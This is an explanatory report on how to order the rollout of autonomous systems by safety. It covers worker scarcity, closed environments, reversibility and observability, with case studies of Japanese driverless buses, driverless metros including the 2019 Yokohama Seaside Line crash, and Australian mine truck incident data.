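# Which domains should receive autonomous AI first on safety grounds

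## What does it mean for a domain to receive autonomy first?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person approving or performing each step. One technology can often do many kinds of work. Similar software can steer trucks around a mine, through a port or along a motorway, and a single AI model can reset an employee's password or change the settings of a live server. Inspectors, engineers and money are scarce, so a government or company that controls access to these uses can rarely allow them all at once and has to choose an order. The order affects how much harm accumulates during the rollout, because new systems tend to fail more often than mature ones.

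The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a small version of this choice. Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, was giving its internal IT requests to an AI system. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The AI handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, about 60% of all tickets, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, the AI proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. The AI does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems, though Dayos plans to reconsider some of these as safeguards improve.

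Dayos ordered its tickets mostly by severity and reversibility. Other planners could start where workers are scarce, where the environment is closed, or where failures are easy to see. Comparing these rules requires defining a few terms.

### The terms

A system has autonomy when it acts without a person approving or performing each step. A program has autonomy if it pays an invoice by itself, but not if it only drafts the payment for a clerk to release. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes autonomy from the range of things a system can do. It describes a hypothetical software agent (an AI model that takes actions through tools) that runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The agent has high autonomy, even though it can do very little because its only tool is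 a calculator.

A domain is a kind of work in a kind of setting, so haulage inside a mine and haulage on a motorway are different domains even if the trucks are identical. Within a domain, the operating conditions are the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which a system has approval. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain", using "domain" in a narrower sense. SAE International (2021), the engineering society behind the best-known scale of driving automation, gives the example of a truck that collects parts at a fenced-off seaport and delivers them to a distribution center 30 miles away, only by day and only on specified roads.

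Containment is how well physical or digital barriers keep a failure from reaching people and systems outside them. A coding agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, can ruin only the files inside it.

Reversibility is how fully and easily people can undo an action, its effects or a whole deployment. IMDA contrasts an agent that books meetings, which can be rebooked, with one that sends emails to outsiders. Some actions look easy to undo but create obligations elsewhere, such as agreeing to a sale.

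Observability is how reliably and how soon people notice a failure and trace it to its cause. The detection lag, the time between a failure and its discovery, is very short when a train stops in a tunnel with passengers aboard, but a wrong ledger entry can go unnoticed until the next audit. At Dayos, a reviewer audits only a sample of the automated tickets biweekly, so a mistake that the employee misses can easily remain undiscovered after an audit.

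Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could do harm, such as miles driven or actions taken. If ten taxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, their yearly exposure would be 500,000 miles. Accumulated harm is the total expected harm across all domains over the whole period of deployment. For driverless trucks, this is the combined expected damage in mines, in ports and on highways, counted from the day the first truck is deployed.

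Failure rates change with experience, so two more terms matter. A pilot is a deployment that its operator deliberately keeps small, to learn from failures while exposure is low. For example, a city might license five driverless buses before it licenses five hundred. Learning transfer is how much experience in one domain lowers the failure rate in another. A truck that has learned to brake for dust clouds in a mine may or may not brake better for fog on a highway.

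### Grades of autonomy

Autonomy comes in levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Railways, carmakers and AI developers now have their own scales, and on each the level depends on what a person still has to do.

| Grade | Trains (GoA) | Road vehicles (SAE) | Software agents (Feng and colleagues) |
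|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff run the train by sight | Driver does all the driving | No such level |
| 1 | Driver drives; system secures route and spacing | Driver drives with sustained help, such as adaptive cruise control | User directs the work; agent helps on request |
| 2 | System also ensures safe speed; driver watches the track | System steers and controls speed; driver supervises | User and agent plan and work together |
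| 3 | System drives and watches the track; staff on board handle emergencies | System drives; a person must be ready to take over | Agent leads and consults the user |
| 4 | Train needs no staff on board | System drives and can bring itself to safety, within its operating conditions | Agent asks for approval only in specified risky cases |
| 5 | No such grade | System drives without limits on operating conditions | User can only monitor |

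Levels with the same number are not equivalent across the columns. GoA4 is the highest grade on the railway scale, but it applies to trains on a particular line, so it is closer to SAE Level 4 than to Level 5. On the software scale, the user may be another AI system, so we cannot always tell from a grade whether a human is involved. *ARC* adopts this scale for rating companies' in-house agents and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

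Other scales for software agents measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of several scales, includes one that runs from automating a single task to performing all tasks without oversight, which combines the breadth of the work with the absence of supervision. The label "consultant" also describes the AI's role on one scale and the user's role on another. A claim that an agent has reached "level 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale is being used.

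Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision made by the developer, separate from the agent's capability. In their example, an agent with the same model, tools and computer can handle the same request, a study of how generative AI has affected the US economy, at different levels. At level 1, the user does the planning while the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports. At level 3, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and comes back with questions. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Morris and colleagues instead expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as AI becomes more capable. The two positions are compatible if capability sets the highest workable level and the developer or operator picks any level up to it.

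A railway can have the equipment to run trains unattended and still keep staff on board. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 with such equipment, but it nominally counts as GoA3, the grade for driverless trains with an attendant, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator. Community of Metros' *Research* on unattended trains found that some metros put attendants on board even on GoA4 lines, the grade for unattended trains.

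A road vehicle's level of automation can change during a trip. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) ties the level to whichever feature is engaged at the moment. Someone in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature is a passenger on the motorway and becomes the driver again at the exit. SAE calls a particular level within particular operating conditions a "usage specification". This is a better unit for deciding what receives autonomy first than the vehicle or the technology, because regulators can approve Level 4 on one road and refuse it on another.

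"First" can therefore mean a higher grade of autonomy as well as an earlier date. The Dayos system took on password resets and failed connections in the same rollout, but only password resets didn't need an engineer's approval, so they came first in the sense that matters for safety. The employee who raised the ticket still confirms the proposed solution, so a strict reader would place password resets a little below full autonomy.

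### Counting the harm

The basic accounting has three terms:

harm per year = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure

For a fleet of trucks this is miles driven, times failures per mile, times the average damage of a failure. Accumulated harm is the sum of this product over every domain *d* and every year *t*:

accumulated harm = Σ over *t* Σ over *d* (exposure × failure rate × harm per failure)

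All three terms can differ between domains and change from year to year. Exposure can grow especially quickly once a domain is open. The Japanese machinery maker Komatsu reported more than 100 of its driverless haul trucks in operation in January 2018 (Komatsu, 2018) and announced its 1,000th in April 2026 (Komatsu, 2026). If the failure rate and hours per truck stayed constant, roughly ten times as many working trucks would mean roughly ten times the yearly harm.

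Risk assessments for a single project often leave out exposure. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, which is sensible for examining one proposed use but poor for ranking several. Suppose two agents process invoices, each gets one invoice in 10,000 wrong, and each mistake costs $200. The agents have the same likelihood of error per invoice and the same impact, but if one handles 1,000 invoices a year and the other handles a million, their expected yearly harms are $20 and $20,000.

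The total harm from autonomous systems also needs a baseline, because people doing the same work cause accidents too, and those accidents continue in any domain that stays closed to autonomy. The Office of Rail and Road expects a technical system that replaces staff to be at least as safe as the staff were. A planner who follows that approach would subtract the harm people would have caused from the harm the new systems cause. It is useful to report this difference alongside the gross figure, so that readers can see both how much harm the new systems cause and whether they reduce harm overall. Adding up deaths, lost money and lost data also requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can change the ranking of domains.

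The four rules affect different parts of this sum. Starting where workers are scarce mainly increases the benefits, which are outside the formula. If a mine cannot find drivers, an autonomous truck moves ore that would otherwise stay in the ground, which makes the truck more valuable but no less likely to hit something. Scarcity can still affect how safe the AI is compared with people, for instance where the alternative is an exhausted driver on a double shift. IMDA does not list staff shortages as a risk factor, and it considers benefits separately.

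Closed environments reduce both the failure rate and the harm per failure. Fewer strangers and fewer surprises mean fewer situations that the system cannot handle, and a fence limits who can get hurt when the system fails. Limiting a software agent's access to external systems has the same two effects. IMDA lists such access as a factor in both impact and likelihood, because an agent that has it can damage other people's systems and is also open to attack through them.

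Reversibility lowers the harm per failure without changing how often the agent fails. Someone restores the deleted file or rebooks the meeting, so the remaining harm is the effort and expense of the repair plus any damage done before it.

Observability reduces the harm from each failure by shortening the time it takes to detect one. If a hypothetical faulty agent corrupts 500 customer records a day, staff will have 1,000 records to repair if they notice after two days, and 30,000 if they notice after sixty. Observability also lowers the failure rate in later years, because engineers can only fix the faults they know about.

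### The order so far

The dates below mark early commercial or public use. They say nothing about how large each domain has become.

- **1981: driverless metros.** Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line that year. By the end of 2023, GoA4 lines made up 11% of the world's metro length, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the international association of public transport.
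- **2008: driverless mine trucks.** Komatsu's trucks began commercial work at a Codelco copper mine in Chile in January, after a trial that started in 2005. A Rio Tinto iron ore mine in Australia followed later in the year.
- **2020: driverless taxis.** Waymo (2020), Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October. Driverless freight trucks reached public highways in the mid-2020s.
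- **2025 and 2026: software agents.** By June 2025 Feng and colleagues could point to products such as OpenAI's Operator, which they placed at level 2, and by mid-2026 IMDA was describing the Dayos agent, which closes most tickets without an engineer. Programs that follow fixed rules have run unattended for far longer.

Each of these dates depends on how much autonomy and how much service one requires. Waymo counts a 2015 trip in Austin as the first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. The passenger, Steve Mahan, was blind, and the car had a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Two years later, *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* (Korosec, 2017) reported that the company's minivans were driving around a suburb of Phoenix without a test driver. The general public could not ride in one for another three years.

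## Should autonomy go first where workers are scarce?

Under the first of the four rules, a government admits autonomous systems to the jobs that employers cannot fill. The best argument for this rule is that refusing the system would not put a person in the job. If a town cannot find a bus driver, a driverless bus takes nobody's job. Without it, the route closes, the remaining drivers work longer hours and get more tired, or the passengers switch to something more dangerous than a bus, usually a car. A planner should compare the driverless bus with those outcomes rather than with a rested professional driver, whom the town does not have.

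Governments can forbid overwork, but this worsens the shortage in the short run. In April 2024 Japan capped truck drivers' overtime at 960 hours a year, which raised fears of too little transport capacity, according to the Digital Society Promotion Council's *Mobility Roadmap 2026* (2026), the Japanese government's plan for automated transport. By 2030 the country could be unable to move up to 25% of its current freight, according to a projection in News On Japan's *Isuzu Begins Full Development of Second-Generation AI Truck*.

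### Japan's driverless buses

Japan has taken the scarcity argument further with buses. The economy ministry estimated a shortage of 21,000 bus drivers in 2024 and expects 36,000 by 2030, Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Firms Tap Self-Driving to Ease Local Transport Woes* (2026). The operators' trade body, the Nihon Bus Association, also projects a shortage of 36,000. According to the public broadcaster NHK, operators needed 121,000 drivers and were about 10,000 short, and the association expects the workforce to fall from roughly 111,000 to 93,000 in fiscal 2030 as drivers age. A shortage of 36,000 would then mean operators need 129,000 drivers. The shortage would grow by about 26,000, with about 18,000 from drivers leaving and 8,000 from growth in the number required. The two estimates of the initial shortage, 10,000 and 21,000, are far apart even allowing for different years, but services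 are shrinking in cities as well as rural areas, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide to the Japanese market.

In December 2023 the government set a target of driverless services at about 50 sites in fiscal 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal 2027, according to the Finance Ministry's review of the *Project to Promote Automated Driving*. Nine places had started Level 4 service by November 2025, according to the transport ministry's *Initiatives to Spread Automated Driving* (2026). In January 2026 the cabinet added a target of 10,000 automated buses, taxis and trucks by fiscal 2030.

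The roadmap lists 12 Level 4 permits up to May 2026. The city of Shiojiri appears twice, and another permit covered the Osaka World Expo, which closed in October 2025, so fewer than 12 places have a regular service. A permit also does not always mean that no driver is on board. Japan had run Level 4 tests only on small vehicles or with a driver on board, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026). In December 2026 the city of Saga was running a paid trial, with six round trips a day until December 22, which the trade magazine Bus Magazine called the first of its kind there in *First Paid Service at Level 4 Equivalent over the Whole Route* (2026).

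In August 2026 the transport ministry chose 37 local projects that plan to offer Level 4 service by fiscal 2027 (*Results of the Call for Automated Driving Subsidies*, 2026). If all 37 succeeded and every earlier permit were still in use, Japan would have about half of the 100 sites it wants.

Most of the known incidents have been minor. The Level 4 service in Eiheiji, Japan's first, stopped running after a slight collision with a bicycle in October 2023, according to the news platform Nordot. In May 2026 a bus in Komatsu scraped a curb in Level 2 mode because the automated system steered too late, according to the city's *Curb Collision of an Automated Bus and Next Steps* (2026). On November 9 a bus in the hot-spring resort of Kinosaki, in Toyooka, moved left to avoid an oncoming truck and scraped a stone wall on its first day of public service, according to *An autonomous bus struck a stone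 wall on its first day*, an entry in The Machine Record, a register of accidents involving autonomous machines. Three weeks later Toyooka still could not say when service would resume (Ziegler, *Japanischer Thermalbadort muss nach Unfall Testbetrieb mit selbstfahrendem Bus auf unbestimmte Zeit aussetzen*, 2026).

A more worrying fault caused a crash in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, in August 2025. A bus on a Tokyo government trial swerved into a roadside tree at about 20 km/h, slightly injuring three of the 15 people aboard. The software had read an out-of-date target position and tried to return to it, and the collision-avoidance function did not engage, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Collision of an Automated Bus in Hachioji* (2025). The Machine Record adds that the target was 22 seconds old and that the bus was moving too slowly for its limit on sharp steering to apply.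 The flaw dated from development. The bus was running at Level 2 with a driver on board, but regulators had already approved the same model for Level 4 elsewhere.

We cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how far the buses drove. Several also happened at Level 2, with a driver responsible for the bus, so they are poor evidence of how often an unattended bus would crash.

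### What counts as a shortage?

The United States has a long-running dispute over whether truck drivers are scarce. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, estimated a shortage of 60,800 drivers in 2018 and about 80,000 in 2021, and warned that the shortage could pass 160,000 by 2030. It calculates the shortage by subtracting the number of drivers at work from the number it considers optimal for the amount of freight.

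Burks and Monaco (2019), in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, used national data on pay, employment and moves between occupations to test whether there was a lasting shortage of truck drivers. They found that the labor market was tight but worked much like others for manual workers. Drivers earned more than people in comparable jobs, and people moved into and out of trucking as they would in any other occupation. Burks and Monaco saw no reason why higher pay would not attract more drivers over time. They did find very high turnover in long-distance truckload haulage, where a carrier fills a whole trailer for one customer and drivers spend long periods away from home.

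The trade group replied that it had always placed the shortage mainly in that segment, and that carriers had plenty of applicants but too few qualified ones. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about what to call a shortage. Carriers struggle to keep drivers in a hard job at the current wage. The trade group calls this a shortage, while an economist would expect a carrier without enough drivers to raise pay or improve the schedule.

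Better pay may also make driving safer. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, studied a large US truckload carrier that raised wages by an average of 39.1% in February 1997. Drivers who stayed through the change had fewer crashes afterwards, and driver turnover fell. The study covers only one company, and a National Academies committee that reviewed pay and working conditions for Congress in 2024 found too little data to settle whether better pay generally improves safety. If the result does hold more widely, raising pay would ease the driver shortage and reduce crashes without any new technology, an option planners overlook when they treat the shortage as fixed.

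Pay affects the safety ranking because it determines the alternative that automation is compared with. Suppose a bus company needs 100 drivers and can hire 80 at $25 an hour or all 100 at $32. At $25, the alternative to automation is a 20% cut in service, while at $32 it is a full timetable with human drivers. The harm that automated buses prevent therefore depends on how much the company decides to pay its drivers.

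Japanese bus companies have less room to raise pay than American carriers. They need official approval to raise their maximum fares, many routes lose money, and the working population is shrinking. A bus company that pays more may take drivers from trucking, which is also short of drivers. Some companies recruit abroad. Hiroshima Kotsu hired two Indonesians in April 2026 who hoped to drive regular routes by the end of the year, according to Japan Today's *Foreign recruits get behind the wheel as Hiroshima bus shortage bites*.

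Automation is also expensive. According to the roadmap, an automated service still costs more than a human-driven one. The city of Fukui budgeted 82 million yen in fiscal 2026 for a project with one 16-seat bus making five trips a day for four weeks, according to the city's *Fukui Automated Driving Introduction Project*. If a driver cost an illustrative 6 million yen a year, the same money would employ 13 drivers for a year. The comparison is harsh because Fukui is also paying for preparation and knowledge that may serve later routes. Still, an operator that says it cannot find drivers should be able to show what it offered to recruit them.

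### Comparing the bus with no bus

In an invented example, the relative death rates per passenger-kilometer are 1 for a human-driven bus, 2 for an automated bus and 10 for a car. If a driver is available, automation doubles the deaths, from 1 to 2. If no driver is available, the route would close without automation, and half of the riders would drive the same distance while the other half stayed at home. The expected deaths would then be 0.5 × 10 = 5 for each passenger-kilometer the bus used to provide, and an automated bus would reduce them to 2.

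The result depends heavily on how many riders would drive instead. If *s* is the share of the lost travel that moves to cars, *c* the death rate for cars and *a* the rate for the automated bus, automation saves lives when *s* × *c* is greater than *a*. With these numbers, *s* must exceed 20%. It could easily do so on a route used mainly by schoolchildren whose parents would drive them, but might not on one used mainly by people who have no car and would stay at home. Without the bus, those people would miss hospital appointments and other trips whose value the death rates don't measure.

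In Japan many of the riders are old, which could strengthen the case for the bus. According to the roadmap, operating mistakes, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, are the leading human factor in fatal crashes caused by drivers aged 75 and over, and their share is about 3.1 times that among younger drivers. If closing a route leads such people to keep their licenses, the average car death rate is too low to use for *c*. The transport ministry also points out that drivers' violations account for about 96% of fatal crashes, but that figure covers all drivers, so it does not show that replacing a professional bus driver would make the bus safer.

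The calculation applies only if the bus would otherwise disappear, which was not the case in many trials. The village of Yahiko, in Niigata prefecture, planned its automated bus as a supplement to an existing local bus whose route would not change, according to the neighboring city of Tsubame's *Yahiko Village's Automated Driving Trial* (2023). The automated bus had 11 seats, including the driver's, and a speed of 20 km/h. Until fiscal 2025, the national subsidy program accepted routes that suited the technology. From fiscal 2026, its basic requirement is that an automated service replace an existing staffed route, according to the Finance Ministry. The change directs subsidies more toward the driver shortage, but it also moves the buses off routes that towns had chosen because they were easy to drive.

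### Who takes over when the system fails?

A shortage of drivers does not make a route easier for an automated system to drive. In Kumamoto's bus trial in late 2025, the system did 85.1% of the driving and people did the rest. The city's *Results of the Automated Driving Trial* reports that the system sometimes could not get around parked vehicles or finish a right turn before the lights changed. The city also had no settled way to help wheelchair users board, collect fares or deal with trouble among passengers. Bus drivers do all of these jobs, so a company that automates only the driving still needs someone to do the others.

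Autonomous buses also need people to supervise them. A Level 2 bus still carries a driver, so a trial at that level saves no labor. Even Level 4 does not ease a shortage if one remote operator watches one bus. The roadmap's goal is therefore for each person to monitor several vehicles, and eventually dozens. For example, a company running 20 buses would need 20 remote operators at one bus each but only four at five buses each. This saves labor by giving each bus less human attention, and two of an operator's five buses may need help at once. Easing the shortage this way would therefore probably lengthen the detection lag.

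Remote supervision can fail in other ways. Shizuoka prefecture's *Causes of the Pedestrian Contact and Measures to Prevent a Recurrence* describes an incident in November 2021, before a planned trial in the city of Ito. A remotely driven vehicle was going downhill when its video link deteriorated, and the brake did not respond when the remote operator pressed it. An attendant in the passenger seat noticed and braked, so the vehicle had slowed by the time its mirror touched a pedestrian, who was unhurt. A service introduced because no one was available to ride along would have had no attendant. Remote districts are often short of mobile coverage and mechanics as well as drivers. The roadmap reports weak coverage on parts of some trial routes and a lack of workshops able to maintain automated vehicles, and says that mountain routes with no signal need special measures.

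An onboard operator needs practice at taking over. In April 2026 Yahiko's bus detected people ahead and control passed from the software to the operator, according to the OECD's *Pedestrians Injured in Autonomous Bus Accident in Yahiko, Japan* (2026). Under manual control the bus mounted the sidewalk and injured two pedestrians. In November a committee appointed by the village presented a draft report that criticized the risk assessment, the training for manual takeover and the vague division of duties with the contractor. It also found that the village had put showing results ahead of safety, according to The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026*. The bus had already caused two accidents before April.

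Scarcity can encourage that kind of haste. Towns that receive the 2026 subsidy must plan for Level 4 along the whole route by fiscal 2027, and must repay part of the money if they miss the target. The condition discourages endless trials but gives towns a financial reason to declare a bus ready. Political pressure also encourages haste. Japan's new regulatory reform minister, Hiroshi Nakatsuka, wants to speed up deployment by "removing various restrictions and collecting data", as Jiji Press reported in *New Japan Minister Seeks Early Spread of Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

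A shortage also makes the deployment harder to reverse. In April 2025 an automated shuttle for the Osaka Expo rolled into a wall after its driver had stopped it manually and got off. Osaka Metro suspended five automated buses and used human-driven ones instead, Kyodo reported. Tokyo put ordinary buses on a shuttle route after an automated one hit a curb in February 2026, according to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*. Both operators could stop and investigate because they had drivers to fall back on. A town whose last driver has retired must choose between running a bus that may be unsafe and running none, and officials will be tempted to keep it running.

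Scarcity is therefore a reason to consider a domain for early autonomy, but it doesn't help much in ranking the candidates. Among routes that would otherwise close for lack of drivers, a planner would still want to start where the roads are simple, the signal is reliable and a neighboring operator can lend a driver.

### Dangerous jobs

People often combine the shortage argument with the argument that machines should take over work that injures and kills those who do it. The two overlap because dangerous jobs are hard to fill, but the second is a safety argument that would hold even for a job with a hundred applicants per vacancy. Haul trucks in mines are a common example. A rockfall that crushes the cab of a driverless truck kills no one, so harm per failure falls even if the truck fails as often as before.

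How much safety improves when workers are removed from a job depends on who bears the risk. Suppose a job kills ten workers a year and no bystanders. An automated system that kills one maintenance worker and three bystanders a year would still save six lives. If the job had instead killed two workers and eight bystanders, removing the workers could save at most two lives, and two more bystander deaths would cancel that gain. Highway trucking is closer to the second case. In US crashes involving large trucks, about 70% of the dead are in other vehicles and fewer than a fifth are in the truck, according to 2021 figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Automation protects the driver by removing them from the truck, but people in other vehicles are safer only if the truck crashes less often or less severely.

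## Should autonomy go first in closed environments such as metros and mines?

A driverless truck that fails on a highway mostly endangers people in other vehicles. A fenced mine has few other vehicles, and a metro tunnel has only other trains. Under the second rule, a planner would therefore automate closed environments before streets and highways.

Failures in closed environments are rarer and do less harm because there are fewer surprises and fewer bystanders. A metro tunnel has no parked vehicles, cyclists or roadworks, so engineers can list most of the situations a train will meet and test it in each one. Mine operators can decide who enters, train them and put a tracking device in every vehicle, while a city cannot screen or train its pedestrians.

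A machine in a closed environment can also stop safely almost anywhere. Engineers call this a "safe state", a condition in which a faulty system does no harm. A metro train that loses contact with the control center can brake and wait, because the signaling system holds back the train behind it. A truck that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Where stopping is safe, a system only needs to detect that something is wrong and brake, without working out how to handle each fault.

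These advantages shrink whenever people cross the barrier, and they do less for people already inside it, such as train passengers.

### Driverless metros

UITP counts a railway as a metro only if no other traffic uses its track. By the end of 2023, 60 urban areas had at least one fully automated (GoA4) metro line, up from 13 in 2000. These lines totalled 2,279 km, about three quarters more than in 2020. Riyadh opened six more lines between December 2024 and January 2025.

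The other 89% of the world's metro network also has exclusive track, but its trains still carry staff. Separating trains from traffic is therefore not enough to remove the crew. Operators add other safeguards, for example on the Kanazawa Seaside Line, a 10.8 km driverless line in Yokohama. Gates on every platform open together with the train doors, and only when the train has stopped in the right place. Staff in a central office watch the platforms and trains on screens and can halt the whole line. A separate system brakes any train that exceeds the permitted speed. The operator also removed the crew gradually. The line opened with drivers in 1989, switched to automatic driving with crew on board in 1992, and began running unattended trains in 1994.

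### How a driverless train ran backwards

At 8:15 p.m. on June 1, 2019, a five-car train at the Shin-Sugita terminus set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) attributes the accident to a single broken cable and a design that let the train move despite the break.

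Two cables set the direction of the motors on these trains, with voltage on the F cable for outbound travel and on the R cable for inbound. When workers built this train in 2013, they left the F cable touching the sharp edge of a steel beam, where inspectors could not easily see it. Six years of vibration wore through the insulation. Less than an hour before the accident, during an outbound trip, the cable short-circuited against the beam and broke. A circuit breaker that served only the direction cables would probably have tripped and stopped the train. The train's breaker also supplied the motor controllers, so it had a higher rating and did not trip.

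Nobody noticed the fault, because the train kept running normally. Its motor controllers stored the last direction they had received and kept using it if both cables lost voltage, so the train continued outbound to the end of the line. The return trip used the R cable, which was intact, so the stored direction changed to inbound.

At Shin-Sugita the ground equipment sent the command to run outbound. The F cable could not carry that command to the motors, so the stored direction stayed inbound. When the ground equipment checked that the train had set its direction correctly, the reply came from a different pair of cables, which select the driving desk at one end of the train or the other. Those cables worked, so the reply was "outbound". This matched the command, so the ground equipment sent the signal to depart.

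The train had about 24.5 meters of track behind it. Three protections might have stopped it in that distance:

- The train had a function for detecting backward movement, but its makers had designed it for trains that roll back slowly when starting on a slope. It needed voltage on the F or R cable to work, and neither had any.
- The speed control system allowed 40 km/h, because the antenna in use was at the outbound end of the train, still in the section of track for departing trains. The train never went faster than 25 km/h.
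- A stricter limit applied in the last section before the buffer, but only once the same antenna entered that section. The rear of the train hit the buffer when the antenna was still 86 millimeters short of it.

The train crashed about eight seconds after it began to move. The buffer could absorb an impact at 10 km/h, less than half the train's speed. The emergency brake came on only because the shock jolted a door open. Control office staff learned of the accident only afterwards, from the brake alarm and a passenger's call.

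A driver would probably have noticed that the train was moving the wrong way and braked. The Safety Board points out that an unattended train must detect such faults itself. In *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, Ishida and Yamamoto (2022) likewise identify the fundamental cause as a motor control system that followed the design of earlier trains with drivers.

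The parts had good records on other trains. On ordinary Japanese trains, the command to apply power generally reaches the motors only if there is also a direction command, so storing the last direction does no harm. The Seaside Line's older trains sent the two commands separately, but their motor controllers did not store a direction, so a train with a broken cable would have stayed still. The new trains combined the older trains' separate commands with the ordinary trains' stored direction. The operator and the manufacturer held 32 design review meetings, and another 31 design meetings included the device makers, but nobody at any of them examined what the stored direction would do if a cable broke.

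Methods that other operators already used could have prevented the accident. Six other Japanese operators of unattended trains compared several readings of the direction, including the one at the motors, and held the train if the readings differed. After the crash, the Seaside Line's operator changed the software so that the motors run only when exactly one of the two cables has voltage, and the train brakes if it moves when neither cable has voltage. The ground equipment now checks the same cables that control the motors.

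Japan had an earlier accident of this kind in Osaka in October 1993, when a driverless train did not brake at the end of its line and hit the buffer, injuring about 200 people. The later train had a different fault and went the wrong way. In both cases the exclusive track kept outsiders safe but could not protect the passengers from a fault in the train.

Two accidents 26 years apart suggest a good record but do not give an injury rate. UITP's figures measure the spread of driverless lines, not injuries, so they show only that cities trust these lines. Even a lower injury rate on GoA4 lines would be hard to attribute to automation. More than 40% of their length in 2023 dated from after 2020, so they tend to have newer equipment than the lines they would be compared with. Platform gates also keep people off the track whether or not the train has a driver.

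### Driverless mine trucks

An open-pit mine is less closed than a metro. A gate keeps out the public, but the driverless trucks share the roads with people driving water carts, graders, bulldozers and pickup trucks. Most of the barriers between them are digital. The control system reserves a stretch of road for each driverless truck, and no other driverless truck may enter it. Vehicles with drivers carry a device that broadcasts their position and a screen that shows the driverless trucks' planned routes. The system sets a protective zone around each of these vehicles, and a driverless truck brakes if its path would cross one. A vehicle without the device needs an escort. The driverless trucks also have radar and laser sensors to detect obstacles that the system is not tracking, and they stop if they lose the network.

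The number of such trucks is growing quickly. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026. Mining Technology reported 3,832 in July 2025 and 2,080 a year earlier, and expected the count to reach only about 5,000 by the end of 2030. These figures overstate how many trucks run without drivers, because they include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may not be using it.

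China had 3,843 driverless haul trucks in July 2026, about two thirds of the total, and accounted for roughly 95% of the past year's growth, but the evidence on safety comes from elsewhere. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review for the US government's occupational safety institute, searched internationally for incident records and found detailed ones only in Australia. By a count it cites, Australia had 706 of the world's 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022. The Australian record therefore covered most of the industry at the time but now covers a minority. Chinese coal mines have different trucks and rules, so their failure rate may differ.

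### Are driverless trucks safer than trucks with drivers?

The most detailed comparison comes from one mine in Western Australia, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) reviewed the mine's incident database for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when it was replacing drivers with an automated system. They found 998 incidents involving haul trucks and sorted them by type and cause.

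| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours driven | 968 | 866 |
| Most common type | Injury to the driver (24%) | Truck left its lane (44%) |
| Next most common type | Another machine hit the truck (24%) | System detected a possible collision (31%) |
| Most common hazard | Driver unaware of the situation (25%) | Condition of the road (27%) |

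On this count, the driverless trucks had only about 10% fewer incidents per hour. But the count covers anything staff entered in the database as affecting health, safety, the environment or finances, so it includes both back injuries and trucks that braked in time. Three quarters of the driverless incidents were trucks leaving their lanes or detecting possible collisions. The comparison is probably unfair to the driverless trucks, because a control system can log every such event, whereas a driver who drifts out of lane and steers back may never report it.

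The results for injuries are very different. The study lists 136 injuries to drivers and three to technicians working on driverless trucks, or about 233 and 6 per million hours driven. Many of the drivers hurt their backs, necks or shoulders because they sat for long periods, drove on rough roads and were in the cab when excavators dropped heavy loads into the truck. Automation prevented these injuries simply by removing the driver from the cab. The count of three leaves out at least one person, the driver of a water cart that a driverless truck hit at Jimblebar in August 2014.

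The researchers first searched the database for health and safety incidents and missed many involving driverless trucks, because staff had recorded them as financial. A company that counted only its safety records would also miss these incidents and overestimate how safe its driverless trucks were. The study also covers only one mine, and the researchers had to interpret many short descriptions to decide what had happened.

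The published rates are also inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues put the rate for all trucks over the whole period at 921 incidents per million hours, which agrees with the separate rates for the two kinds of truck, but their highest rate for any single year is 858. The average for the period cannot be higher than the rate in every year, so some of the figures must be wrong or rest on different counts of hours. The study's most striking result, a 91% fall in incidents between 2014 and 2018, comes from the yearly figures. Haight and Burgess-Limerick repeat this result as evidence that driverless trucks have a much lower risk of collision, as does *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper. The result needs checking against the mine's own records before anyone relies on it.

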